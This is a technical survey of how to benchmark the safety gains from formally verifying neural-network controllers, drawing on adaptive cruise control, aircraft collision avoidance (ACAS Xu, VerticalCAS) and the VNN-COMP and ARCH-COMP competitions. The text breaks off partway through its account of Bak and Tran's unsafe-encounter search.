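# Measuring how much verification improves the safety of autonomous systems that use machine learning

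## What verification promises and what a benchmark of its impact must measure

A learning-enabled system is a machine, such as a vehicle or an aircraft, with at least one component trained on data instead of programmed by hand. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a model of a system meets a stated requirement in every case allowed by a set of assumptions. Industry has long applied verification to software and computer hardware, and researchers have since built tools to verify neural networks. They compare these tools on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test problems. The benchmarks mostly measure how many problems a tool can settle and how quickly. They do not measure whether using a tool leads to fewer accidents.

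### A car that follows another car

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at the driver's chosen speed on an open road and slows it when another car is ahead. It is a standard small example in research on learned controllers. *NNV* (2020), which presents a verification tool of the same name, uses it, as does *Closing the Loop* (2026), where the lead car brakes abruptly. In both papers, a neural network with five layers of 20 units sets the following car's acceleration. In *NNV*, it does so every 0.1 seconds.

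A specification is a requirement written precisely enough for a tool to check. "Keep a safe distance" is too vague, but *OVERT* (2021) gives a-precise version in which the gap must be at least 1.4 times the car's own speed, plus 10, at every time step from 1 to 55. With distances in metres and speeds in metres per second, a car travelling at 30 must leave 52 metres.

To prove such a property, a tool starts from a set of situations, such as every start in which the lead car's speed is between 29 and 30. It computes a region containing every acceleration the network could choose for that set, then a region containing every position and speed the two cars could reach before the next decision. It repeats this for each later decision. If no region overlaps the states in which the gap is too small, the property holds for all the starting situations.

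A verification result depends on its assumptions, the conditions under which the proof holds. In *NNV*, the tool found the cruise controller safe for lead-car starting speeds of 29 to 30 when it used a linear model of the vehicle, but unsafe for the same speeds when it used a nonlinear model. The developers had trained the network with the linear model, and it performed much worse with the nonlinear one.

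Some safety proofs cover trips of any length. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses a condition that must be true at the start and that every decision must preserve: the gap is positive, and 2B × gap ≥ (relative speed)², where B is the strongest available braking. A car closing on another at relative speed v and braking at B needs a distance of v²/2B to lose that closing speed, so the condition means that the gap leaves enough room for emergency braking. If every decision preserves it, the cars never collide, however long the trip. The check of the network sets B at 100 and allows at most 0.1 time units between decisions. If the units are metres and seconds, a braking value of 100 is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, far beyond any road car. A claim about a particular car would require repeating the check with that car's brakes.

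These are closed-loop properties, which describe what the whole system does over time, as each output of the network changes its later inputs. An open-loop property describes the network's output in a single run for a set of inputs, such as braking whenever the gap is under 20 and shrinking. Open-loop properties are easier to prove, but a collision results from many decisions in a row.

### Proof, testing and run-time monitoring

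Testing means running a system in a finite number of cases, on the road or in simulation. It can use the real car with all its parts, but it can miss failures in cases the testers did not try. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) shows how much testing may miss. The verification tool found 14,917 regions of situations in which a highway driving network, trained in a simulator by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), violated the specification. One likely reason is that cars in front very rarely braked in the simulator, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond. A successful proof would have ruled out a crash between the two modelled cars on a trip of any length, which no amount of test driving can do.

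A proof usually covers a model of the system rather than the system itself. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that for many complex systems, engineers can only run tests or formally verify an abstraction. Size also limits what can be proved. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argued in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that existing methods could not deliver provable guarantees for such systems at all, and proposed statistical guarantees, which bound the probability of failure. Tools have since improved. At a seminar in Shonan, Japan, Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University said that current methods could handle networks of up to around 100 million parameters, according to the seminar's report, *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled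 Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026). The seminar still judged that current methods could not fully verify a realistic perception system, which identifies objects from camera and radar signals.

A run-time monitor checks the system in operation and switches to a safe action when a condition is about to fail. *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* (2021) applies monitoring to a neural cruise controller that measures the gap by radar. Monitoring the current situation is a smaller task than proving that a condition holds in all situations. But *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, notes that a monitor has no independent access to the truth. If it relies on the same radar as the controller, it shares the radar's errors. Someone must also choose the safe action in advance. In an example from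 Leahy and colleagues, a monitor detects weakening brakes, and someone must already have decided whether the car should brake earlier from then on, stop altogether or keep to less hazardous conditions.

Monitors can also fail. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), a learned safety filter with no safety proof overrode the controller whenever the situation looked unsafe, yet only 46.4% of 1,000 simulated runs stayed safe. This is one failed baseline in one experiment, so it doesn't establish a general failure rate for monitors, but it shows that a benchmark cannot award safety points just because a system has a monitor.

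### Tool performance, system safety and verification impact

Three questions about verification are easy to confuse: how good the tool is, whether the system is safe, and how much safer verification made it.

Competitions between verification tools measure tool performance. The networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) include some for database indexing and video streaming, while the ARCH-COMP category that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025) describe covers closed-loop control. A tool scores well by settling many problems, whether it proves the controllers safe or unsafe.

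System safety depends on how often things go wrong. Bensalem and colleagues write the error of a trained classifier as

error = Σ 1{N(x) ≠ f(x)} × O(x)

where N(x) is the network's answer to input x, f(x) is the correct answer, the bracketed term equals 1 when the two differ and 0 otherwise, and O(x) is the probability that x comes up in use. The same weighting applies to driving if situations on the road take the place of single inputs and a collision takes the place of a wrong answer. The expected frequency of each kind of situation is then the scenario distribution. Two controllers that fail in equally many kinds of situation can have very different accident rates, because one fails in heavy traffic every morning and the other only when a lorry sheds its load. The 14,917 regions in the highway study carry no such weights. They prove that the controller was defective, and leave open how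 often it would have crashed.

Verification impact is the difference in safety between a verified system and a comparable one developed without verification, so it cannot be measured by examining the verified system alone. Leahy and colleagues give the example requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. If a verified car meets this requirement with 0.9 accidents per million hours, the impact of verification still depends on how a comparable unverified car would have performed. Verification prevented about one accident in twenty if that car would have had 0.95 accidents per million hours, but more than nineteen in twenty if it would have had 20.

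Scores for tools also leave out whether developers act on the results. Verification makes traffic safer only when they do, by retraining the network, narrowing the conditions of use, adding a monitor or holding the product back. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) includes such a procedure for cruise control. The tool finds regions where the controller is unsafe, and the developers add examples from those regions with full braking as the correct response and retrain. They repeat the cycle until the tool finds no more unsafe regions. The paper also reports on a method that fine-tunes the controller on a safety-based reward, without using a verifier during training. None of that method's five training runs produced a controller that was safe in simulation when the trials began just inside the boundary at which a collision is still avoidable. Comparing the two methods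 is close to a test of impact, since both try to make the same kind of controller safe, but the comparison doesn't include how often ordinary traffic brings a car so near that boundary.

*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) gives the best evidence that provable safety and measured safety can improve by different amounts. It compares a verification-based training method with several baselines. On a lane-following task, no baseline had a proof of safety for more than 8 steps, and the new method extended the proof about tenfold. But every baseline was already more than 99.9% safe over full runs of 500 steps. The new controller was 100% safe, so the gain was less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the controller performed markedly worse on the task itself. On a vehicle-avoidance task, the proof grew by less, from 13 steps to 50, but safety improved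 more. The best verified baseline violated safety more than 10% of the time, and the new controller never did.

In a simulated drone task, the baseline with the longest proof, 4 steps, was unsafe over 40% of the time. The safest baseline had a proof of only 3 steps and was unsafe nearly 12% of the time. All these figures come from simulations that compare ways of training a controller, so they don't estimate how much verification improves safety on the road. They are enough to rule out using proof length as a measure of that improvement.

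### The parts of an application-based benchmark

An application-based benchmark is a shared test built around a complete task and its hazards and scored by what the system does. It needs seven parts to measure the impact of verification.

| Part | What its designers have to settle | For the car that follows another |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The whole job and its operating domain, the conditions in which the system has to work | Following traffic on a motorway, with sudden braking ahead and cars cutting in |
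| Requirement | The harm to avoid, and a specification that a tool can check | No collision with the car ahead; a minimum gap at every moment |
| Comparison | A system of the same kind, developed with similar effort but without verification | The same type of network, improved by testing alone |
| Metric | A number for the difference in harm | Collisions per million hours for each car, or the risk ratio, which divides one probability by the other |
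| Estimate | A way to obtain that number, with its uncertainty, when collisions are rare | Simulated trips, weighted by how often each situation occurs |
| Credit for proof | How far a proof about a model may lower the estimated risk of the real system | Credit only where the real brakes and radar match the assumptions |
| Check against outcomes | Evidence that better scores go with less harm in use | Crash records of cars with each kind of controller |

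The comparison between teams that verify their controllers and teams that don't is the hardest of these to keep fair. Developers who verify a controller also spend more time on it, write down its requirements and find errors along the way. If the team that doesn't verify has a smaller budget, the benchmark also measures the effect of that difference. The requirement can distort the results too, in a way that is harder to notice. A car that stands still never hits the car ahead, so a benchmark that doesn't measure useful driving would reward a controller that never moves.

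### What researchers have asked for

*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss, Cooke and colleagues, 2020) reports on a series of workshops whose participants wanted new benchmarks and testbeds to track progress. It suggests that agreed requirements, like datasets in machine learning, could draw researchers towards common problems. It also holds that a safety argument is useful only in the context it was made for. Because safety depends on context, *Science of Safe AI* similarly calls for competitions or benchmarks with a variety of safety problems and metrics.

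Most benchmark problems for neural networks have concerned image classifiers, and the typical property is that a small change to the image does not change the label. To add variety, a track on neural-network verification at the 2023 AISoLA conference collected models and specifications from other fields, including aircraft maintenance, maritime search and rescue, malware detection and chemical distillation. Johnson made a related complaint at Shonan in 2026 and wanted the field to turn to language tasks and robots. Covering more fields helps to show where tools apply, but it does not measure task outcomes. For example, a network that predicts the wear of an aircraft part can satisfy its specification without anyone knowing how many in-flight failures that prevents.

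Several groups say the difficulty lies in connecting the properties of components to outcomes. Leahy and colleagues, who write for a working group of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, want methods to break down an accident-rate requirement into requirements on sensors, planning and control, and to verify that the breakdown is correct and complete. They reject waiting for road statistics instead, because people would be exposed to unverified systems while the data came in. Deshmukh, Könighofer and colleagues, in *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Mobility*, the report of a February 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, also list the problem of tracing an outcome such as not running over pedestrians down through each level to the individual parts. Participants there thought that engineers should test perception at the level of the whole system, because a misperception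 matters for its effect on what the vehicle does. Zheng and colleagues, who consider the tools, likewise judge that guarantees for single components often fail to match the system-level properties that practitioners care about.

Writing down the requirement is also difficult. In *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods Join Forces for Reliable Autonomy*, the report of another Dagstuhl seminar in September 2024, Jansen, Kochenderfer and colleagues say that specifying properties for large networks with complex inputs such as images is as important as making the tools scale. No one has a formula for "a pedestrian is in the picture". The Shonan participants considered even "avoid collisions" far too weak a requirement for an autonomous vehicle.

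These groups come close to asking for a measure of verification's impact, but they don't ask for one. The Shonan report calls for benchmark suites that compare experts who use large language models with experts who work without them, on tasks such as writing specifications. That would show whether the models reduce the effort of verification. Leahy and colleagues focus on requirements, methods and the communication of results, and do not address how many accidents verification prevents. There may also be a commercial reason to want that number. In the aerospace discussion at Dagstuhl, one participant remarked that "safety does not sell", and the group considered whether academics should place more emphasis on the economic benefits of verification. Measuring verification's impact would eventually require data from systems in use, which Topcu and colleagues saw as a chicken-and-egg problem: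 developers need assurance before they can deploy autonomous systems at scale, but they cannot complete that assurance until they have deployed them.

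## What existing verification competitions score

Researchers compare verification tools for neural networks at two annual competitions. VNN-COMP, which began in 2020, covers open-loop properties, and a category of ARCH-COMP covers closed-loop properties. Both publish their networks, properties and results, so they are an obvious source of material for measuring the impact of verification.

### How VNN-COMP awards points

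*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition whose basic unit is an instance, which consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In a typical instance, the network recognises handwritten digits, and the property is that its answer stays correct for every image within a small distance of a given one. A tool can report that the property holds, that the network violates it, or that the result is unknown. If it reports a violation, it must also supply a counterexample, which is an input that causes the violation. The organisers run the network on that input to check.

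A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is that the property holds or that it is violated. A wrong answer loses 150, and a tool that crashes, gives up or runs out of time scores 0. The penalty discourages guessing, because a tool that is right with probability p has an expected score of 10p − 150(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.9375. SobolBox, a 2025 entrant, did something close to guessing. It sampled each network's outputs and reported that the property held if it found no violation, a method its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound". It had 1,439 correct answers and 55 wrong answers or missing counterexamples, so it was right about 96% of the time and its score was still positive. That risk is reasonable in a contest, but a single false proof in a safety argument could put a dangerous controller on the road.

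The organisers add up each tool's points on a benchmark, which is a set of related instances, and rescale them so that the best tool gets 100. A tool's final score is the sum over all benchmarks. In 2026, under the same scoring rules, a benchmark on classifying sentences had 1,080 instances and one on safety certificates for controllers had 12. For a tool that settled every instance in both, one controller instance counted as much as 90 sentence instances. The best tool gets 100 whether it settles every instance or a tenth of them, so the score does not show how hard a benchmark is. Scores from different years are therefore not comparable, and Kaulen and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

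The organisers set time limits to stay within their budget. The limits for all instances in a benchmark can total at most six hours. The ACAS Xu benchmark, whose networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has 186 instances, so each gets 116 seconds. When researchers first verified these networks, some instances took days. A manufacturer could easily wait that long for a proof about an aircraft, but a proof that takes three minutes earns no points in this benchmark.

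### Why a violation earns as much as a proof

Awarding equal points for proofs and counterexamples is the sensible way to compare tools. The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, and a tool has done its job if it settles a question either way. Developers need both kinds of answer. If only proofs earned points, competitors would have no reason to build a good search for counterexamples, and tools would waste time trying to prove false properties.

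Because a tool earns the same points for proving a network safe as for finding a violation, its score does not measure how safe the networks are. A tool that finds a violation in each of a benchmark's 100 unsafe controllers earns 1,000 points. If engineers then repaired all 100 controllers and the tool proved each one safe, it would again earn 1,000 points.

In some benchmarks, a violation has no bearing on safety. One encodes logic puzzles, half of them solvable, as networks to test whether tools give correct answers. Another requires the network's output to stay above or below a random number.

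### The results for 2025 and 2026

Seven tools finished the 2025 competition. The table gives their results in the regular track, which had 16 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 1,600.

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Violations found | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 |
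| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 2 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 0 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 |

The winner got 42% of its correct answers by showing that a network violated the property being checked. NNV ranked above nnenum despite solving about 500 fewer instances, because it entered 15 benchmarks and nnenum entered 11. The score rewards tools for covering more benchmarks, which is useful information for someone choosing a tool.

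The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, the size of an image classifier called VGGNet-16. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a tool only has to search a two-dimensional region. In the VGGNet-16 benchmark, some properties let a single pixel vary, and others let all 150,528 of the image's values vary.

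Kaulen and colleagues report that the best tools have converged on computing bounds on the network's output on a graphics processor, and splitting the problem into smaller parts when the bounds are too loose. The organisers also found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples broke a property on one computer but not on another. They published a second set of results with a small tolerance for this, in which NNV and nnenum swapped places. For later years, Kaulen and colleagues suggest tuning tools less to individual benchmarks and, in the longer term, requiring tools to output proofs that others can check.

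*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that thirteen tools from eleven teams took part. α,β-CROWN won again. vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, came second. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that runs a standard search for counterexamples and then tries two standard ways of computing bounds, came ninth. Its developer entered it partly to find out which benchmarks have become too easy. If SuperSimple can settle nearly every instance of a benchmark, that benchmark no longer separates good tools from mediocre ones. Nobody has entered an equivalent baseline for safety, such as a controller that developers improved by testing alone.

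### Who proposes the problems and who votes on them

Most of the competition's benchmarks come from the people who build the tools, so they shouldn't be assumed to be a sample of the problems industry faces. Of the 22 benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues describe, teams with a tool in the 2025 competition proposed 12. The α,β-CROWN team alone proposed seven, one of them jointly with researchers at Northeastern University. These proposals do not explain why α,β-CROWN won, because its score of exactly 1,600 in the results with the rounding tolerance means that no tool beat it on any of the 16 regular benchmarks, including those that other teams had proposed.

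The entrants then vote. Benchmarks that at least half of them choose join the regular track, and the rest go to a separate extended track. Since a tool scores nothing on a benchmark it can't run, each team has a reason to vote for problems its tool already handles. The 2026 edition had 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones. Vehicles and aircraft were well represented among the extended ones, with one benchmark on adaptive cruise control, two new versions of the aircraft problem, and one benchmark from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. File formats may explain much of the vote. Four of the six extended benchmarks, including the cruise control and both new aircraft ones, were available only in the latest version of the competition's specification language, while every regular benchmark also came in the old version.

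Proposers also choose instances for their difficulty. For a benchmark of small image-recognition transformers, the α,β-CROWN team removed images for which a standard attack found a counterexample and images that a simple method could verify. For another image benchmark, the team removed the easy proofs and kept a small proportion of instances, about 18%, with known counterexamples, to catch tools that report false proofs. Konstantin Kaulen proposed a benchmark for 2026 after running α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. The tool ran out of time on 2,994 of them, and his benchmark supplies instances of this kind.

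Filtering makes for a better contest, because instances that every tool settles, or that none does, don't affect the ranking. But the share of instances with a violation then depends on what the proposer removed. That share can't be used to estimate how often a network fails in use, because the estimate would require instances that follow the scenario distribution.

### Benchmarks from real applications

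A few benchmarks come from organisations that have their own application in mind. Collins Aerospace proposed three networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from its sensor readings. The properties to verify include that the estimate stays stable when some of the readings change by 5% to 40%, and that it moves in the right direction as the readings shift. The company says it proposed the benchmark because certification authorities will want evidence of this kind before they approve learned components. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory contributed networks that predict how to run a power grid. For these networks, a tool has to show that the worst violation of physical and operating limits, such as the capacity of a transmission line, stays within a tolerance. The researchers acknowledge that the changes in demand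 they test do not exactly match physical laws.

NN4SysBench, which the α,β-CROWN team developed with the Northeastern researchers, takes its networks from computer systems. Some predict where a database has stored a record, others predict how many records a query will return, and others choose the quality of a video stream. The properties to be verified require that a prediction's error stay within bounds and, in some cases, that a larger input give a larger output. The original database index used a tree of networks, in which the first network's prediction determines which network runs next. Verification tools could not handle that switch, so the proposers trained a single larger network to replace the tree. A proof about this replacement does not apply to the index that a database would use.

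Other proposers made similar changes. The power-grid team built the calculation of violations into the network because the specification language had no trigonometric functions. A drone-stability benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. In an object-detection benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team swapped most of the detector for a much smaller network. Each change lets more tools attempt the problem but makes the problem less closely connected to the application. The latest version of the specification language, which supports nonlinear operations and properties of several networks, should make some of these changes unnecessary.

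Two benchmarks from 2023 test perception for driving. In the first, by researchers at Stony Brook, one network draws a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and another estimates the distance from the image. A car needs this kind of estimate to follow another car. The tool has to prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. The only inputs are the distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, which makes the search far smaller than one over every pixel. However, the proof covers only images that the first network can draw. The benchmark also leaves out how the car responds to the estimate, so it can't show whether an error of two metres would lead to a crash or to slightly late braking.

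In the second, Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara used three networks that recognise traffic signs. The most accurate correctly classified 96.45% of German signs but only 81.5% of Chinese ones. The benchmark's 45 instances test whether small changes to the pixels of nine photographs of German signs alter a network's answer, so a network could pass all of them and still misread almost one in five Chinese signs.

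### ARCH-COMP and the cruise-control benchmark

ARCH-COMP comes closer to safety because its properties are closed-loop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents results from four tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The participants choose the benchmarks in an online forum and do not rank the tools. The report lists whether each tool proved a property, found a violation or reached no answer, and how long it took. The 12 benchmarks are the same as in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), which kept them from 2024. The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The answers hardly changed from 2025 to 2026. The most notable progress was in the speed of JuliaReach, which took 14 minutes on one pendulum problem, down from 40 the year before.

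Keeping the benchmarks fixed helps developers see how their tools improve, but it also means that faulty controllers are not repaired. For example, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all confirmed that the controller for a simple model of an airplane violates its requirement, and it remains in the set for tools to find the violation again.

One of the 12 is the standard cruise-control problem. At the start, the car ahead is travelling at 32 to 32.2 metres per second and the following car at 30 to 30.2, with a gap of 79 to 100 metres. The car ahead then brakes at about 2 metres per second squared. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. All four tools proved that it does, taking between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds.

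This requirement is easy to meet under the benchmark's equations. In the least favourable start, the gap is 79 metres and the following car travels at 30.2 metres per second, so it must keep a gap of at least 52.3 metres. The car ahead slows from 32 to about 23 metres per second and covers about 139 metres in the five seconds. A following car that held its speed would cover 151 metres, reducing the gap to about 67 metres, still well above the limit. The same car would break the requirement between six and seven seconds after the braking began and would hit the car ahead after a little more than ten.

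So a controller that ignores the car ahead would pass, and a safety benchmark with this scenario could not distinguish controllers that brake from those that don't. The narrow starting ranges and short duration are acceptable for testing tools, which must track two cars and a network through 50 decisions while keeping their bounds from growing too loose.

### VerticalCAS and violations that no controller could avoid

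VerticalCAS advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It consists of nine neural networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Every second, the network for the previous advisory selects the next one. The pilot can follow an advisory at different accelerations. After an ordinary instruction to climb, for example, the pilot can accelerate upward at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

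In the benchmark, the pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the other one and is descending towards it at one of four speeds. The two must be more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds, whatever accelerations the pilot chooses. Tools that can't efficiently track every possible choice may instead assume that the pilot always chooses by the same rule. CORA's developers ran it once with a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration and once with one who always picks the worst, meaning the one that brings the aircraft closest together. CORA proved two of the four cases safe with the middle acceleration and one of the four with the worst, and found violations in the rest. CROWN-Reach gave the same results.

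The last column of the table is calculated from the benchmark's equations. The strongest acceleration in the benchmark is g/3. An aircraft that is descending at v feet per second and accelerates upwards at this rate sinks vt − (g/6)t² feet in t seconds. When g is 32.2 feet per second squared, v is 25.5 and t is 2, it sinks 29.5 feet. If it started 129 feet above the other aircraft, 99.5 feet remain.

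| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration | Smallest separation with the strongest climb (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved | 111.5 |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violation | 105.5 |
| 25.5 | Violation | Violation | 99.5 |
| 28.5 | Violation | Violation | 91.8 |

At the two fastest descents, no advice from any network could have satisfied the requirement for every start in the range. Passing below the other aircraft would not help, since the pilot would have to drop more than 200 feet in one second. Four of CORA's five violations therefore result from the starting conditions. Different advice could have prevented only the violation at 22.5 feet per second, where an immediate instruction to make the strongest climb would have kept the aircraft far enough apart.

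A violation here is also not yet a near mid-air collision, which Sasaki and colleagues define as less than 100 feet of vertical and less than 500 feet of horizontal separation. The test runs from 25 to 15 seconds before the aircraft lose their horizontal separation, so a pilot who comes within 100 feet vertically during the test still has time to climb away. A tool is equally correct whichever of the five violations it reports. A measure of safety would have to follow the encounter to its end and compare the advice with the best possible advice.

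### Comparing two controllers for the same task

Two other ARCH-COMP benchmarks include more than one controller for the same machine, which is a first step towards a comparison. For a double pendulum, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the controller labelled "less robust" meets its requirement and found a violation by the one labelled "more robust", so the less robust controller would rank higher by number of proofs. These results can't show which is safer, because the more robust controller has to keep the pendulum within tighter limits, though for a shorter time.

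The navigation benchmark avoids this problem. Two controllers must steer a robot past the same obstacle to the same goal from the same starting positions. The developers trained one in the ordinary way and the other on whole sets of possible states, to make it more robust. CORA proved both safe, taking 412 seconds for the first and just over 2 for the second. JuliaReach and immrax produced a proof only for the second. The benchmark's designers wanted to know whether this kind of training makes a controller easier to verify, and here it made verification much easier. Both controllers always avoid the obstacle and reach the goal from these starting positions, so they are equally safe within the benchmark.

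## Choosing the task and stating the safety requirement

To turn an application into a benchmark, designers name the harm they want to prevent, define the operating domain, and model the machine, its sensors and the traffic around it. They also estimate how often each situation occurs and write a requirement for the whole system. Researchers have taken most of these steps for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, and their results depended heavily on their choices.

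Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is about to come too close. ACAS X is its successor, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft, which can also advise turns. The developers of ACAS X compute its advice in advance, as Katz, Moss and colleagues explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). A program works backwards from the moment of collision and scores each possible advisory in each situation, with a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for alerts. It stores the scores in a table that the system uses in flight.

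Even a reduced version of the table for turns had 120 million situations with five scores each. It needed over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) therefore trained neural networks to reproduce its scores in a thousandth of the space.

The public benchmark consists of 45 such networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. The system runs one of them each second. The inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The outputs are scores for five advisories: a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) to either side, a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to either side, and "clear of conflict",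 which means no turn is needed.

### The hazard, the operating domain and the model

The harm to prevent is a mid-air collision, but researchers usually count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. They do this because a simulator can detect near mid-air collisions without data on the shape of either aircraft. Katz and colleagues put the chance that a near mid-air collision is an actual collision below one in ten. The distance limits reflect the size of crewed aircraft, and researchers have proposed smaller ones for small drones.

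Unnecessary alerts are a second harm. TCAS gives many of them in busy airspace, and pilots who receive too many may stop trusting the system. A drone that turned away from every distant aircraft would be useless, so a benchmark has to limit alerts or at least count them. Julian and colleagues counted alerts and how often the system reversed the direction of a turn.

The closed-loop benchmarks take their operating domain from the networks' training data. The domain includes distances up to 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles), drone speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second, intruder speeds of 0 to 1,200 feet per second, and every direction and heading. The networks ought to work throughout these ranges, so they are a reasonable starting point, but few real drones would need all of them. The top speed, for example, is about 710 knots, which is faster than sound at sea level. Designers of a particular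 drone would start from its speeds and the airspace it flies in.

The simplest model of motion treats each aircraft as a point that keeps a constant speed and turns at exactly the advised rate. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) also provides a model of an F-16 fighter, which uses 16 numbers to describe each aircraft and includes engine lag. Other simulators add people and equipment. The one in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) has separate models for the sensors, the pilot's response and the aircraft's motion, and takes its traffic from a statistical model of US radar data.

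### What the ten open-loop properties leave out

*Reluplex* (2017), which presents an early tool for verifying neural networks, defines ten open-loop properties for the 45 networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* still uses the same ten. Property 5, for example, requires a strong right turn when the intruder is near and approaching from the left.

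In the original experiments, the tool proved six of the properties for every network tested, found violations of two, and ran out of time on at least one network for each of the other two. One of the violations showed a situation where a network disagreed with the table, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. The other violated property, property 2, requires that "clear of conflict" never receives the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower, and 35 of 36 networks violated it. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. Competitors in VNN-COMP still earn points for finding violations of property 2.

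*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) gives a method for computing what share of the inputs violates property 2. For three of the networks, the method narrowed this share to a margin of less than 0.7% within an hour. The calculation treats all inputs in the range as equally likely, so it does not measure how often violations would occur in flight, still less the probability of a collision.

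Property 3 shows how little an open-loop proof can mean for safety. It covers cases where the intruder is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, and the aircraft approach each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. The property forbids "clear of conflict" in these cases, and the tool proved it for all 42 networks tested. But the aircraft will meet in less than a second, and in that time the strongest turn moves the drone about 22 feet sideways. If the two are at the same height, they will pass well within 500 feet whatever the network advises. The property is still a sensible check that a network has learned the table, but advice that could prevent the near miss would have to come much earlier.

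The closed-loop requirement follows the encounter from its beginning. If ρ(t) is the horizontal distance after t seconds and τ(t) is the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, then

for every encounter with ρ(0) > 60,760 feet and every later t: never both ρ(t) < 500 feet and τ(t) = 0.

A third kind of requirement is that the networks agree with the table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, apply this requirement to HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems based on early prototypes of ACAS X. They run the network on every situation in the table and store the correct advice wherever the network gets it wrong. The combined system then matches the table in all of these situations, so it should be about as safe.

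A network can disagree with the table and still be safer. In Julian and colleagues' simulation of 1.5 million encounters, a single large network disagreed with the table in 2% of situations but had about 18% fewer near mid-air collisions than the table. They explain that the table's advice jumps from one stored situation to the next, while the network smooths out these jumps. A benchmark that scored agreement with the table would have penalised the network for differences that may have made it safer.

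### Bak and Tran's search for unsafe encounters

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the closed-loop requirement for the 45 networks and found it was false. They made assumptions that favoured the system: the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows each advisory exactly and immediately.

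Their method works backwards from the near mid-air collision. It divides all possible near mid-air collisions into about 1.27 million groups, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds, headings and last advisory. For each group, it calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It then runs the networks on those earlier situations and keeps only the ones in which a network would have given that advisory. It repeats this step, going back one second at a time. If no earlier situations remain, nothing can lead to that group of near mid-air collisions. If it reaches a situation in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a path from a permitted start to a near mid-air collision.

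Positions, speeds and angles vary continuously, so there are infinitely many situations to check. Bak and Tran therefore round these values before passing them to the networks, at first to the nearest 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. A proof then covers only a system that rounds its inputs in the same way, but the researchers can replay any failure on the original networks without rounding. If the original system avoids the collision, they make the rounding finer and search again.

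The first search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter in which the original system failed. The paper describes four:

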